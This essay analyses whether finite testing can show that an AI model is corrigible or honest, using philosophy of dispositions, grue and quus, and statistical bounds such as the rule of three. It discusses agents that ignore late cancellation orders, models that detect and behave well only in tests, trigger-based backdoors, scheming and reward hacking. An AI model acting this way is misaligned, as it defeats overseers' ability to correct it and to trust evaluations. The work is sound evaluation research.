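The idea of a permissible exception is still helpful, because it makes the reason for a failure matter as well as the number of failures. If a model fails to stop because a dropped connection kept the instruction from reaching it, most people would not count this against the claim that it stops when told, but they would if the model ignored the instruction because it had nearly finished the task.

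Rooij and Schulz (2021), in *Natural Kinds and Dispositions*, also use sentences of this type, but they follow a suggestion of Quine's and explain a thing's dispositions by its natural kind. On their account, a drop of liquid is flammable because it belongs to a kind of liquid that burns. This works well for liquids, but it is less clear what natural kind a trained model belongs to, since models with the same design can behave differently after different training.

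### Counting cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, drop the proviso and count cases:

*x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases.*

A C-case is a specific scenario, actual or merely possible, in which the stimulus condition holds and every causally relevant detail is settled. When the stimulus is being dropped, a C-case fixes the height, the floor, the angle and so on. Cases with packing material count too, but a glass is still fragile because it would break in enough of the others. A concrete block with one weak corner is sturdy because it would break in so few cases.

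The account also explains how dispositions come in degrees. A conditional is either true or false, so it cannot express that one thing is more fragile than another. If a crystal glass would break in 700 of a thousand specified drops and a tumbler in 200, the crystal glass is more disposed to break when dropped. Context determines how large a proportion is needed. Vetter estimates that a typical fragile thing would break in at least 70 per cent of drops. In Manley and Wasserman's example, Fred counts as disposed to become violent in the evening even if he does so on only about a third of evenings. If "fragile" means disposed to break across all situations, not just drops, the required proportion could be under 1 per cent, because in most situations a glass is sitting safely in a cupboard.

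Vetter objects that the account doesn't say what a "suitable" proportion is suitable for. Defining it as whatever proportion makes the ascription correct explains very little. *Teleological Dispositions* offers a counterexample to the account. A computer's processor is disposed to overheat under a heavy load, which is why engineers fit fans and a heatsink. Anyone able to build such a processor can also cool it, so in nearly all cases, actual or possible, it does not overheat. The account therefore wrongly implies that the processor is not disposed to overheat.

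Another objection is that infinite sets of cases have no natural proportions. Suppose that a glass breaks if it falls more than 1 metre, and consider all heights up to 10 metres. There are infinitely many, and we cannot show by counting that the glass breaks when dropped from most of them, since every height below 1 metre can be paired with exactly one height above it, with none left over. If we measure the range in metres, the glass breaks in 90 per cent of it. But we could equally measure the same drops by landing speed, which grows with the square root of the height, and then the glass breaks in only about 68 per cent of the range.

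Manley and Wasserman suggest that some cases may have to count for more than others. Troy Cross replies that it is then hard to see how their account improves on appealing to "normal conditions", since someone still has to decide which cases matter most.

### Does it help that a model's inputs are finite?

A language model has an enormous but finite number of possible inputs, so there is a definite proportion on which it would misbehave, and no one has to choose between metres and speeds to define it. Models therefore seem to escape the objection.

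The proportion is useless, however, because nearly all possible inputs are gibberish. Even if 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary made sense at each position, which is a generous estimate, only about one in 10¹⁷⁰ inputs of 100 tokens would make sense throughout. Long inputs also far outnumber short ones, since each additional token multiplies the number of possible inputs by 50,000. If all inputs count equally, "the model is honest" means roughly that it is honest when given a random string of tokens of the maximum permitted length.

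Counting only inputs that meet the stimulus condition does not help much, because the great majority of inputs that contain an instruction to stop surround it with noise. The proportion is meaningful only if some inputs are given more weight than others. The obvious choice is to weight them by the deployment distribution, meaning how often each situation occurs in actual use.

### Two agents with the same score

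Suppose an evaluator gives each of two agents, A and B, 1,000 tasks and cancels every task before it is finished, including ten that the agent has been working on for more than an hour. Agent A ignores 1 per cent of cancellations, whether early or late, so it fails about ten times. Agent B obeys every early cancellation but ignores all ten late ones, so it also fails 1 per cent of the test.

A hospital then uses the agents for long jobs, and 30 per cent of its cancellations come after the first hour. Agent A still fails 1 per cent of the time, but agent B now fails 30 per cent of the time. In general, if *w* is the share of late cancellations and *f* is the rate at which an agent ignores each kind, its overall failure rate is

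*w* × *f*(late) + (1 − *w*) × *f*(early).

For A this is always 1 per cent, and for B it equals *w*.

| Who is cancelling | Share of late cancellations | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer with only short jobs | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| The evaluator | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The hospital | 30% | 1% | 30% |
| Someone who always waits an hour | 100% | 1% | 100% |

B is the better choice when late cancellations make up less than 1 per cent of the total, and A is better when they make up more. The test happened to use 1 per cent, the only mix at which the two agents score the same. Only the weights given to the two kinds of cancellation change from one row of the table to the next.

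### Who sets the weighting

The company that sells the agent will probably weight situations by ordinary use. It can estimate the frequencies from its records, but these describe past customers, and one new hospital customer can change them. The right weighting for one buyer may also be wrong for another. Mellor imagines a prefabricated bridge that would break if dropped on the way to the site but not under traffic. He calls it fragile under dropping and not under vibration, rather than asking whether it is fragile overall, so the haulier and the traffic engineer both learn what they need to know. An evaluator could likewise report that B reliably stops early in a task and does not stop late in one.

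A security team has to assume that someone will look for the worst case and use it every time, so it cares about the highest failure rate in any situation, not the average in ordinary use. An adversary who wants an agent to keep running after its owner cancels it will delay every cancellation of B by an hour. A is also vulnerable if he can keep trying. If A has a 1 per cent chance of failing each time, he has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

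Other people will weight situations by what is at stake. Suppose that ignoring an ordinary cancellation costs $10, but one cancellation in 100,000 would stop a mistaken payment of $10 million. If an agent ignores 1 per cent of both kinds, the average loss per cancellation is about 10 cents from ordinary failures and $1 from the rare ones. About 91 per cent of the expected loss comes from a situation that a test of 1,000 typical tasks would probably not include. An overseer who wants a corrigible system in case of an emergency has good reason to use this weighting, even though it differs greatly from ordinary use.

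These three weightings can lead to different verdicts on the same model, and none is correct for every purpose. This partly vindicates Cross, since choosing a weighting is much like deciding which conditions are normal. But a developer can write down a weighting before the test. Announcing in advance that late cancellations will count for 30 per cent makes a claim that the results could refute, whereas deciding that late cancellations are unusual after seeing B's failures lets the developer keep saying that the agent stops, whatever the results.

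### Whether "corrigible" tolerates exceptions

The number of exceptions allowed also depends on the word. "Fragile" allows many, while "watertight" allows hardly any, since a boat with one hole is not watertight. Corrigibility seems closer to watertightness, because a model could have an excellent average record and still resist correction in the unforeseen situations for which overseers want it to be corrigible.

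If "corrigible" requires a failure rate of exactly zero, hardly any model that samples its answers is corrigible, and the word no longer separates the models that people should worry about from the rest. The softmax formula gives every token a probability above zero, so a model that samples from all of them has some chance, however small, of writing anything, including a refusal to stop. Many systems discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which rules out some outputs but not necessarily the ones that matter.

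It seems better to ask what the exceptions are like, as Fara's account suggests. Suppose A's failures come from random sampling, with a fresh draw for each new instruction. An overseer can repeat an instruction that fails, and the chance that both attempts fail is 1 in 10,000, so overseers can plan for these failures. Repeating a late cancellation to B achieves nothing, and B's failures occur when the agent has done the most work and may have the most to undo. A model can reasonably count as corrigible despite a low rate of scattered failures, at least where one failure is not catastrophic and there is time to repeat the instruction. It should not count as corrigible if there is a whole kind of situation in which it reliably refuses, even if that kind is rare.

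Vetter points out that if a case fixes only the probability of the manifestation, the proportional account needs two thresholds, one for how probable the manifestation must be within a case and another for how many cases must reach that level. She prefers to treat each case as a complete possible history with a single outcome, which requires only one threshold, unless the more complicated version can explain something that hers can't. Agents A and B may be an example. Both obey 99 per cent of the time across all the outcomes of the evaluator's test, but A responds at least 95 per cent of the time to every kind of cancellation, while B falls short for one kind. For a trait like corrigibility, requiring every kind to pass is a sensible second threshold.

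### What belongs to the model and what the speaker chooses

The probability that a given system returns a particular answer to a particular input is a fact about that system, regardless of whether anyone measures it or what anyone means by "corrigible". How often a particular hospital cancels jobs after the first hour is a fact about the hospital, not the system.

The person who calls the model corrigible chooses which system she is describing, what counts as accepting correction, how to weight the cases, and where to set the threshold. These choices can be better or worse for a purpose, and it would be a mistake to use the evaluator's mix of cancellations to advise the hospital. But two people who agreed on every probability could still disagree about whether the model is corrigible, and further testing would not settle it.

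If one model fails less often than another in every kind of situation, it has the lower overall failure rate however those situations are weighted. A and B cannot be ranked this way because each does better on one kind of cancellation. An agent that ignored 0.5 per cent of early cancellations and 0.5 per cent of late ones would be more reliable than A for the hospital, for the customer with short jobs and for someone trying to exploit it, so no one would have to agree on what is normal to rank it above A.

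## The argument that finite evidence cannot settle a disposition

Ranking agents by their failure rates assumes that we know those rates for every kind of situation. But an evaluator knows only what happened in the cases she tried and has to infer the rest. Several writers have recently applied to AI an old philosophical argument that no amount of testing can justify that inference.

### The premises and a formal version

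The argument runs as follows:

1. A trait such as corrigibility or kindness concerns what a model would do in an unbounded range of situations.
2. Any test record covers only finitely many situations.
3. For any finite record, there are possible systems that would produce the same record but behave differently elsewhere, so that some of them have the trait and others lack it.
4. Therefore, no finite test record settles whether a model has the trait.

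*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) illustrates premise 3 with imaginary agents that have to cross a grid without stepping on lava. In 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge, but in actual use they appear only half the time. Three different agents cross safely in the tests. The first avoids lava everywhere. The second finds its way by the guardrails and fails without them. The third has the goal of taking as few steps as possible, and uses the guardrails to decide whether to keep to the safe path or risk a shortcut.

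His theorem assumes that the evaluator sees a finite set of exchanges, that a model's behaviour may depend on signs that distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that two models exist which behave identically in the tested exchanges and differently in others. The proof takes a few lines. If two models give the same probability to every answer at every point in the test, they also give the same probability to every possible set of results, so no way of reading the results can tell them apart, however many times the test is repeated.

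The assumption that such a pair of models exists already contains most of the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility, and stresses that tests remain informative. Premise 3 is the philosophically interesting one, and its best-known defences are by Nelson Goodman and Saul Kripke.

### Green and grue

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that past regularities don't logically guarantee future ones. Goodman added a harder problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1954). A thing is "grue" if it is green until some future time, say the start of 2040, and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far has been green, which is also what we would have seen if emeralds were grue. Someone who generalises from "green" expects green emeralds in 2040, and someone who generalises from "grue" expects blue ones, though both expect the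 future to resemble the past.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words need a date depends on which words we start with. If "bleen" means blue until 2040 and green afterwards, then a green thing is one that is grue until 2040 and bleen afterwards, and people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would think "green" was the word with a date in it. His own solution was that we may generalise with words that people have often generalised with successfully. Few philosophers have been satisfied with this, but hardly anyone concludes that we have no reason to expect green emeralds. Philosophers usually conclude that the reason has to come from something besides the list of observed emeralds.

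A corresponding rival to "stops when told" is "stops when told until 2040, and ignores the instruction after that". This rival is easier to test in a frozen model than the equivalent rival about emeralds. The weights contain no clock, so the model can only learn the date from its input, and an evaluator can write any date into a prompt. But the evaluator has to think of the date as a possible trigger, and she can't think of every trigger.

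### Plus and quus

Kripke's example, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), concerns what people mean by their words. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks her for 68 plus 57. She answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she ought to say 5, because in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

*x quus y = x + y if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.*

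All her past answers fit both functions. Kripke thought the sceptic's suggestion absurd, but he asked what fact about the woman made it false. She might say she learnt a general rule, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together. The sceptic will ask how she knows that she did not mean something equally odd by "count".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic grants that the woman has perfect knowledge of her own past behaviour and mental states. The puzzle is therefore usually taken to be about whether any fact makes it true that she meant addition, whereas Goodman's puzzle is about which prediction the evidence supports.

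An obvious reply is that the fact is a disposition. Handfield and Bird describe two men, Don and Van, who have given the same answers to every sum so far, although Don would answer 125 to the new one and Van would answer 5. Kripke had three objections to this reply:

- A person's dispositions are finite. Let quus differ from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to add in a lifetime. Then Don's dispositions fit both functions, even if we know all of them.
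- People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions fix what she means, she means a function for which 28 is correct, and she has made no mistake.
- A disposition concerns what someone *would* answer, and meaning concerns what she *should* answer.

Even if Kripke is right, there can still be a fact about what a model would do. His sceptic accepts that Don would answer 125 and denies only that this makes it true that he means addition. A developer who calls a model corrigible is making a claim about what it would do, which requires no theory of meaning. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply quus to language models and object that an appeal to dispositions raises the question of how we know that a model has a "plus" disposition and not a "quus" one. This is a good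 question about evidence, but asking it presupposes that the model has one or the other.

Simon Blackburn answered the objection from finitude by arguing that ordinary dispositions also extend to situations that will never arise. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian replied that the glass would be the same kind of object on Alpha Centauri, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that is no reason to think she could beat him with the brain she has. A language model's dispositions likewise end at the longest input it can take. This limit barely weakens a claim about shutdown, since nobody can give the model an instruction too long for it to receive. But it does matter if the developer later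 extends the limit and repeats the old claim.

Models can behave in a quus-like way on inputs well within the range they accept. Barman and colleagues tested models on sums of increasing length and found that accuracy was nearly perfect up to the length of the numbers in their training, then collapsed. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range, sometimes by a lot, but none removed the collapse. Barman and colleagues argue that a system that had learnt the rule would carry on correctly or get gradually worse as it ran short of memory.

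They also say that the quus problem predicts this, which seems wrong, because Kripke's argument applies just as much to someone who adds perfectly. Also, an ordinary finite test with longer sums was enough to find the collapse. The experiment does show that training can produce functions that agree with a rule over one range and depart from it outside that range, so such rivals are not only hypothetical.

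### Is a rare failure an error?

Martin and Heil hoped to defend the dispositional answer to Kripke by arguing that a fink or a mask is present when someone makes a mistake in addition. Handfield and Bird argue that Kripke's objections depend on the simple conditional analysis, and agree that finks and masks refute it. Suppose a man answers 456 when asked for 189 + 277, which is 466. Because he gave that answer when asked, the analysis implies that he was disposed to answer 456 and was not disposed to answer 466. If the analysis is false, neither conclusion follows.

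Handfield and Bird think this defence fails when the interference is inside the person. They allow an exception, which Michael Fara proposed, for temporary interference. A man who gets stomach-ache from lemons may still be disposed to get it just after drinking milk, and a drunk man may still be disposed to add correctly. But poor memory and mortality are permanent, so if a sum would take 200 years, a man who is certain to die sooner is not disposed to finish it.

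Handfield and Bird argue that if the man has both dispositions, one to add correctly and one to forget to carry, there must be some reason to treat one as the rule he is following and the other as a mistake. They call this the "privileging problem". A pocket calculator with a ten-digit display suggests a possible solution. Its processor would add longer numbers if someone fitted a bigger display and memory, so we could say that the processor follows the rule for addition and the other parts limit it. But adding long numbers involves storing the digits already worked out, so a processor without memory may not be adding at all. We would also need a reason for choosing the processor alone over the processor with its memory.

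The same problem arises when a developer says that a model's honesty is its real character and its lies are errors. Handfield and Bird suggest that evolution might explain why one of a person's dispositions is privileged over the others. For a model, the closest equivalent is probably what training selected for. This will not always support the developer's claim. If the people who rated the model's answers rewarded flattery, then training selected for flattery, and the honest answers are the errors.

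Now suppose that a model told to stop does so in 999,999 runs out of a million. Whether the remaining run is an error *against* its disposition or part of it depends on the cause:

- If a hardware fault corrupted the calculation, something outside the model masked its disposition to stop.
- If the model drew an unlikely token, the failure is part of a probabilistic disposition, namely to stop with a probability of 0.999999. Handfield and Bird find it much less implausible for an object to have opposed dispositions when both are probabilistic.
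- If one unusual wording in a million makes the model carry on every time, the cause is internal and permanent. On Handfield and Bird's view, the model is not disposed to stop when it receives that wording.

All three are errors in another sense, because the developer wanted the model to stop. That standard comes from the developer, not from the model's dispositions, which is roughly Kripke's point that what someone would do doesn't determine what they should do.

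Jared Warren's more recent defence of the dispositional answer requires that a person answer with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and that the ratio of her wrong answers to right ones approach zero as she answers more questions. A frozen model with a constant failure rate does not meet the second condition, since its ratio settles at about one in a million however many instructions it receives. That condition seems too strict for a tester's purposes. A different objection, made in the encyclopedia, is that "normal" may have to exclude every situation in which the person means some other function, so that the definition assumes what it is supposed to explain. The phrase "other things being equal" raised the same difficulty for glasses and wires.

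### Are the premises true?

Premise 1 is not quite true as stated, because any one model has a finite, though enormous, number of possible inputs. The argument requires only that this number be far larger than anyone can test. But a large range of cases doesn't by itself make a property hard to establish, since one measurement of a body's mass is enough to predict how it would behave under any force. The premise is a problem for establishing corrigibility and kindness because nobody has a formula for them like the one for mass.

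Premise 2 is true of tests that run a model and look at its answers. A mathematical proof about a network is a different kind of evidence, and it could cover many inputs at once.

Premise 3 is trivially true if "possible systems" means any function, since we can always write down a function that matches the record and then does something else. But nearly all of these functions are too complicated for an actual model to compute. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 1.6 × 10¹³ possible settings, while there are 2 to the power of 10⁴⁷⁰ ways to assign "complies" or "refuses" to the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ inputs of 100 tokens.

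Many simple rivals remain. A model might behave well unless its input contains one particular string of 20 tokens, which a network can easily store. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ such strings, and each gives a different rival that passes nearly any test. Santos-Grueiro built a milder example by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply when its prompt contained an explicit sign of evaluation and to behave differently when the prompt conveyed the same thing implicitly. So premise 3 is true even if we count only systems that someone could build, but it does not imply that ordinary training is likely to produce any of them.

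On this reading of premise 3, the conclusion follows if "settles" means "logically guarantees". Some people who use the argument want a stronger conclusion.

### Arvan's version for language models

Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, presents the argument as a proof that he had published in the journal *AI & Society*. Marcus Arvan is a philosopher at the University of Tampa. His version can be reconstructed as follows:

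1. People can give a language model an unlimited number of prompts and put it in an unlimited number of situations, so there is no practical limit to the number of functions it might have learnt.
2. To ensure that its behaviour fits human values, researchers would have to know how it would behave in all those situations.
3. Their evidence, whether it comes from the model's answers or from its inner workings, covers only a tiny part of them.
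4. For every acceptable function that fits the evidence, infinitely many unacceptable ones fit it equally well.
5. So researchers can never reliably tell that a model has learnt an acceptable function.

Arvan compares two functions a model might learn. The first is to tell humans the truth. The second is to tell them the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. He says that both fit all the evidence available before that date, so no research could show which one a model had learnt. That date has passed without any model taking power over humanity. Each function of this kind eventually becomes testable, but Arvan can always propose another with a later date.

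Arvan attributes the difficulty to scale. Even chess has more possible sequences of moves (between 10¹¹¹ and 10¹²³, by his figures) than the universe has atoms, and a language model is far more complex. But the chess example partly works against him, because a few pages of rules determine which moves are legal in every game. A programmer who has checked the code that applies those rules can be confident that a chess program will never make an illegal move, even though she has watched almost none of the possible games. A language model is harder to assess because nobody wrote down the rules it follows.

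From this he concludes that "AI safety researchers are attempting the impossible", but his premises show at most that researchers can't be certain whether a model is aligned, meaning that it acts on the intended values. A model could still be aligned even if nobody could prove it. The premises also leave open whether researchers can have good evidence that falls short of certainty.

In the *AI & Society* paper, Arvan goes further and says that misalignment is always vastly more probable than alignment, because vastly more misaligned functions fit the evidence. Counting functions does not show this, because for every function that starts lying on some future date, we can define a harmless one that starts signing off with "Kind regards" on the same date, so neither family outnumbers the other. Even infinitely many possibilities can also have a small total probability. If a function that starts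 lying next year has a probability of 0.5 per cent, one that starts the year after has 0.25 per cent, and so on, halving each time, their total probability is 1 per cent.

Published replies to Arvan are hard to find, but a similar dispute had already taken place over "scheming", in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Some people argued that scheming was likely because a schemer can have almost any goal, while a model that isn't scheming must have a benign one. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail on new ones than fit the examples and succeed on new ones, so by this reasoning training should nearly always produce a function that fails, but it usually doesn't. They describe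 an experiment in which some networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but got less than 53 per cent of new ones right, little better than guessing. The network that training produced scored 98.5 per cent on the new examples.

Belrose and Pope's objection to counting functions is strong. Several people who take scheming seriously accepted it, but said that their own argument had weighted goals by how likely training was to produce them. The objection does not refute that version, since a network can generalise well on new pictures and still acquire the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues, for example, trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The objection therefore removes a reason to expect misalignment but gives little assurance that a particular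 model is not misaligned.

Arvan's proposed remedy is also hard to reconcile with his argument. He thinks people can make AI systems behave well only in the way they do with one another, through policing, military force and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But finite evidence is compatible with as many alternatives to "obeys the law when the police are watching" as to "tells the truth". If such evidence never supported a claim about the future, nobody could know from past cases that a deterrent would keep working. Arvan might answer that policing responds to what people have done, so it doesn't depend on predicting what they will do. That is a good reason to keep monitoring models after release, but it helps little in the case that most worries him, in which a model misbehaves only once nobody can correct it.

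### Failing to entail and failing to support

Evidence entails a conclusion if the conclusion can't be false when the evidence is true, and supports it if it makes the conclusion more likely. The four-step argument shows that a finite record does not entail that a model has a trait. If that made testing models useless, it would make testing anything else useless too. Engineers who drive loaded lorries across a new bridge see finitely many crossings, and a bridge could survive all of them and still collapse under a later lorry. A drug trial covers a few thousand patients, and millions of people then take the drug. We trust friends who have never had the opportunity to steal a fortune from us.

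Support can be calculated with Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability it gives to the evidence and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an evaluator begins with three hypotheses about a model:

| Hypothesis | Before testing | Chance of passing 200 tests | After 200 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest everywhere | 50% | 100% | about 98% |
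| Lies in 5% of all situations, including tests | 49% | about 0.0035% | under 0.01% |
| Honest in tests, lies elsewhere | 1% | 100% | about 2% |

After the tests, she can practically rule out a model that lies now and then, and her confidence that the model is honest has risen from an even chance to near certainty. But she still thinks "honest everywhere" is 50 times as likely as "honest in tests". The tests cannot change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict the same results.

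Arvan is therefore right that passing a test gives no reason to prefer a hypothesis to a rival that makes the same predictions about the test. But he overlooks that we may have other reasons to prefer it. If the evaluator had started with even odds, 200 passes would have left them even. Her confidence depends on whether she had good reason to think "honest in tests" so unlikely before testing.

We usually know where such judgements come from. Engineers can ignore the rival hypothesis about red lorries because they understand how steel carries a load, and that doesn't depend on paint or the day of the week. Doctors know that people's bodies are broadly alike, though regulators keep collecting reports because rare side effects still turn up. With people, we can draw on our knowledge of ourselves and of everyone else we have met. Lewis argued similarly against Kripke that adding is more natural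 than "quadding", which differs from adding when the numbers get large. Boghossian doubts that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. But a tester only needs to know which functions this kind of training tends to produce, which doesn't require a general theory of naturalness.

### What is different about models

That kind of background knowledge is old and extensive for bridges and drugs, but thinner for trained models. A child who can add five-digit numbers can usually add eight-digit ones, perhaps with a few more slips, so her five-digit sums are good evidence of what she can do with eight. In the addition experiments, the models' accuracy collapsed without any such gradual increase in errors. Barman and colleagues add that some benchmarks meant to test unfamiliar inputs may use inputs quite close to the training data, in which case a good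 score shows only that the model can handle small changes. An evaluator who assumes that a model extends a pattern as a person would may be wrong about where the model will fail.

Rival hypotheses are also harder to ignore when the thing being tested might detect the test. A bridge cannot detect an inspection, but in 2015 regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while it lasted. The hypothesis "clean in tests, dirty on the road" would have seemed contrived for an older car. Researchers exposed the difference with a finite number of measurements on the road, which settled the matter for practical purposes. There is evidence that some language models represent the difference between tests and ordinary use, so the hypothesis that they behave well in tests and badly elsewhere is hard to dismiss in advance.

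Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this sensitivity can matter. Suppose tests and ordinary use are equally likely beforehand, and let *I* be the information, in natural units, that the model's input gives about which of the two it is in. *I* is 0 if the input reveals nothing and about 0.69 if it shows for certain which one it is. The probability of any behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most √(2*I*). This limit is 10 percentage points when *I* is 0.005, but when *I* is 0.69 the formula allows any difference.

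The formula gives evaluators a reason to make tests resemble ordinary use. But "the input" includes everything the model receives, and any real difference between the two settings is information about which one the model is in. For example, a model that runs a power station receives messages from the station, and unless the test reproduces them convincingly, the model can tell from them that it is not in a test.

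There is also no long record of similar systems. People have built bridges for thousands of years and learnt from many collapses, but developers replace their leading models within months, and a new model may differ from the last in ways that nobody has catalogued. A single model may, however, hold millions of conversations in a day, far more than any person has in a lifetime, so its own record can grow quickly for as long as the developer keeps the weights fixed. But that record consists mostly of ordinary conversations. As Arvan points out, no language model has ever held power over humanity, so nobody has seen how one behaves when it does.

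## What a run of passed tests does establish

Statisticians can calculate how strongly a run of passed tests supports a claim about a model's failure rate, meaning how often the model would fail on tests drawn from a stated collection of situations. If the model has passed every test so far, the record rules out high failure rates but not low ones.

### Three divided by the number of tests

If a model has an unknown failure rate *p*, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1 per cent, it passes 300 in a row about 5 per cent of the time. With a failure rate of 2 per cent, it does so about 0.23 per cent of the time. An evaluator who has seen 300 passes in a row can therefore reject failure rates above 1 per cent, because such a run would be very unlikely at any of those rates.

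*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact cut-off for medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. With 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is the *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for *n* above about 30 the limit is close to 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three. For 99 per cent confidence the limit is about 4.6/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. It also warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has observed look more frequent than it is, because 3/*n* is the highest rate compatible with the record, not an estimate of the actual rate.

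"95 per cent confidence" means that if the true failure rate is at or above the limit, a clean run of this length has at most a 5 per cent chance. This is not quite the same as a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the evaluator believed before testing. If she began by treating every failure rate as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 95 per cent.

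If a model passes 3,000 randomly sampled tests of one kind, we can be about 95 per cent confident that its failure rate on that kind of test is below 0.1 per cent. A rate just under 0.1 per cent would still produce nearly 10,000 failures in 10 million uses.

| Passes without a failure | Failure rate is below | Failures this allows in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
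| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

To show by this method that a model will fail no more than about once in its first 10 million uses, an evaluator needs 30 million tests, three times the number of uses.

### Which assumptions models break

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The system stays the same. Frozen weights meet this condition well, but a developer who rewrites the system prompt after the tests has a new system with no tests behind it.
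- Each test is an independent draw. Suppose an evaluator makes 3,000 prompts by rewording 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the scenario alone determines whether the model fails. She then has 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10 per cent.
- The tests come from the distribution that the claim is about. Evaluators often write difficult prompts on purpose, and customers find new uses after release.
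- The model responds to a prompt in a test as it would in use. Test awareness breaks this assumption.
- The grader notices every failure. If she notices only half of them, 3,000 passes put the limit at 0.2 per cent. She may never notice a convincing lie.
- Nobody has fitted the model to the tests. If a developer retrains a model until it passes the same 3,000 prompts, the passes mainly show that the training worked on those prompts.

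*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied and for how long, before accepting that a drug caused none. The same questions apply to a model, and an evaluator can address most of them by writing more varied prompts, checking her graders and keeping some tests secret. Unrepresentative prompts and a model's awareness that it is being tested are harder to deal with, because running more tests doesn't correct them.

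### Replaying real conversations

Developers with access to past conversations can reduce both problems. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this for its own models. The company took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Other models then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. After the release, OpenAI ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the two rates.

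Across three releases, 60 pairs of predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Williams and colleagues also compared the method with a standard test set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92 per cent of the comparable cases, against 54 per cent for the standard set. The models showed signs of test awareness about as often in the replays as in real traffic, and much more often in traditional evaluations.

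The method did less well against a simple baseline, which predicted that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the method was more accurate than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average, partly because many rates had hardly changed. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay environment and the real one, such as how tools behaved, rather than from changes in what users asked.

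An error by a factor of about 21 shows that the 95 per cent figure does not cover every source of error. It allows for chance in which conversations the evaluator drew, but not for differences between the replay and actual use. The same graders scored both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two would not reveal a kind of failure that the graders systematically miss.

Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and API users, so their rates describe only the remaining ChatGPT traffic. They set the threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003 per cent of conversations. By the rule of three, it takes 100,000 replays without a failure to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a behaviour's rate is below that threshold. A behaviour just below it would still appear about 30 times in every million conversations.

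### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when tests and use differ. One of the examples is a self-driving car whose test drives hardly ever include snow. An owner in a snowy region meets snow on nearly every trip. Srivastava calls the feature that changes the system's behaviour a trigger, and defines four quantities:

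- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in actual use contains it.
- *L* is the loss gap, the difference between the average loss on inputs with the trigger and on inputs without it, where 0 is harmless and 1 is the worst possible.
- *m* is the number of tests.

Consider a passive evaluator, one who draws her tests at random from the test distribution and looks only at the model's answers. She wants to estimate the average loss in use. Srivastava proves that for some model her expected error is at least

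(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

The proof compares a safe model, which ignores the trigger, with an unsafe one, which reacts to it. The two behave identically on every input without the trigger, but their average losses in use differ by at least δ*L*. The chance that *m* tests include no trigger is (1 − ε)ᵐ. When that happens, the evaluator sees the same results from both models and must give them the same estimate, which is wrong by at least δ*L*/2 for one of them. If the two models are equally likely, she makes an error that large in at least half of such cases.

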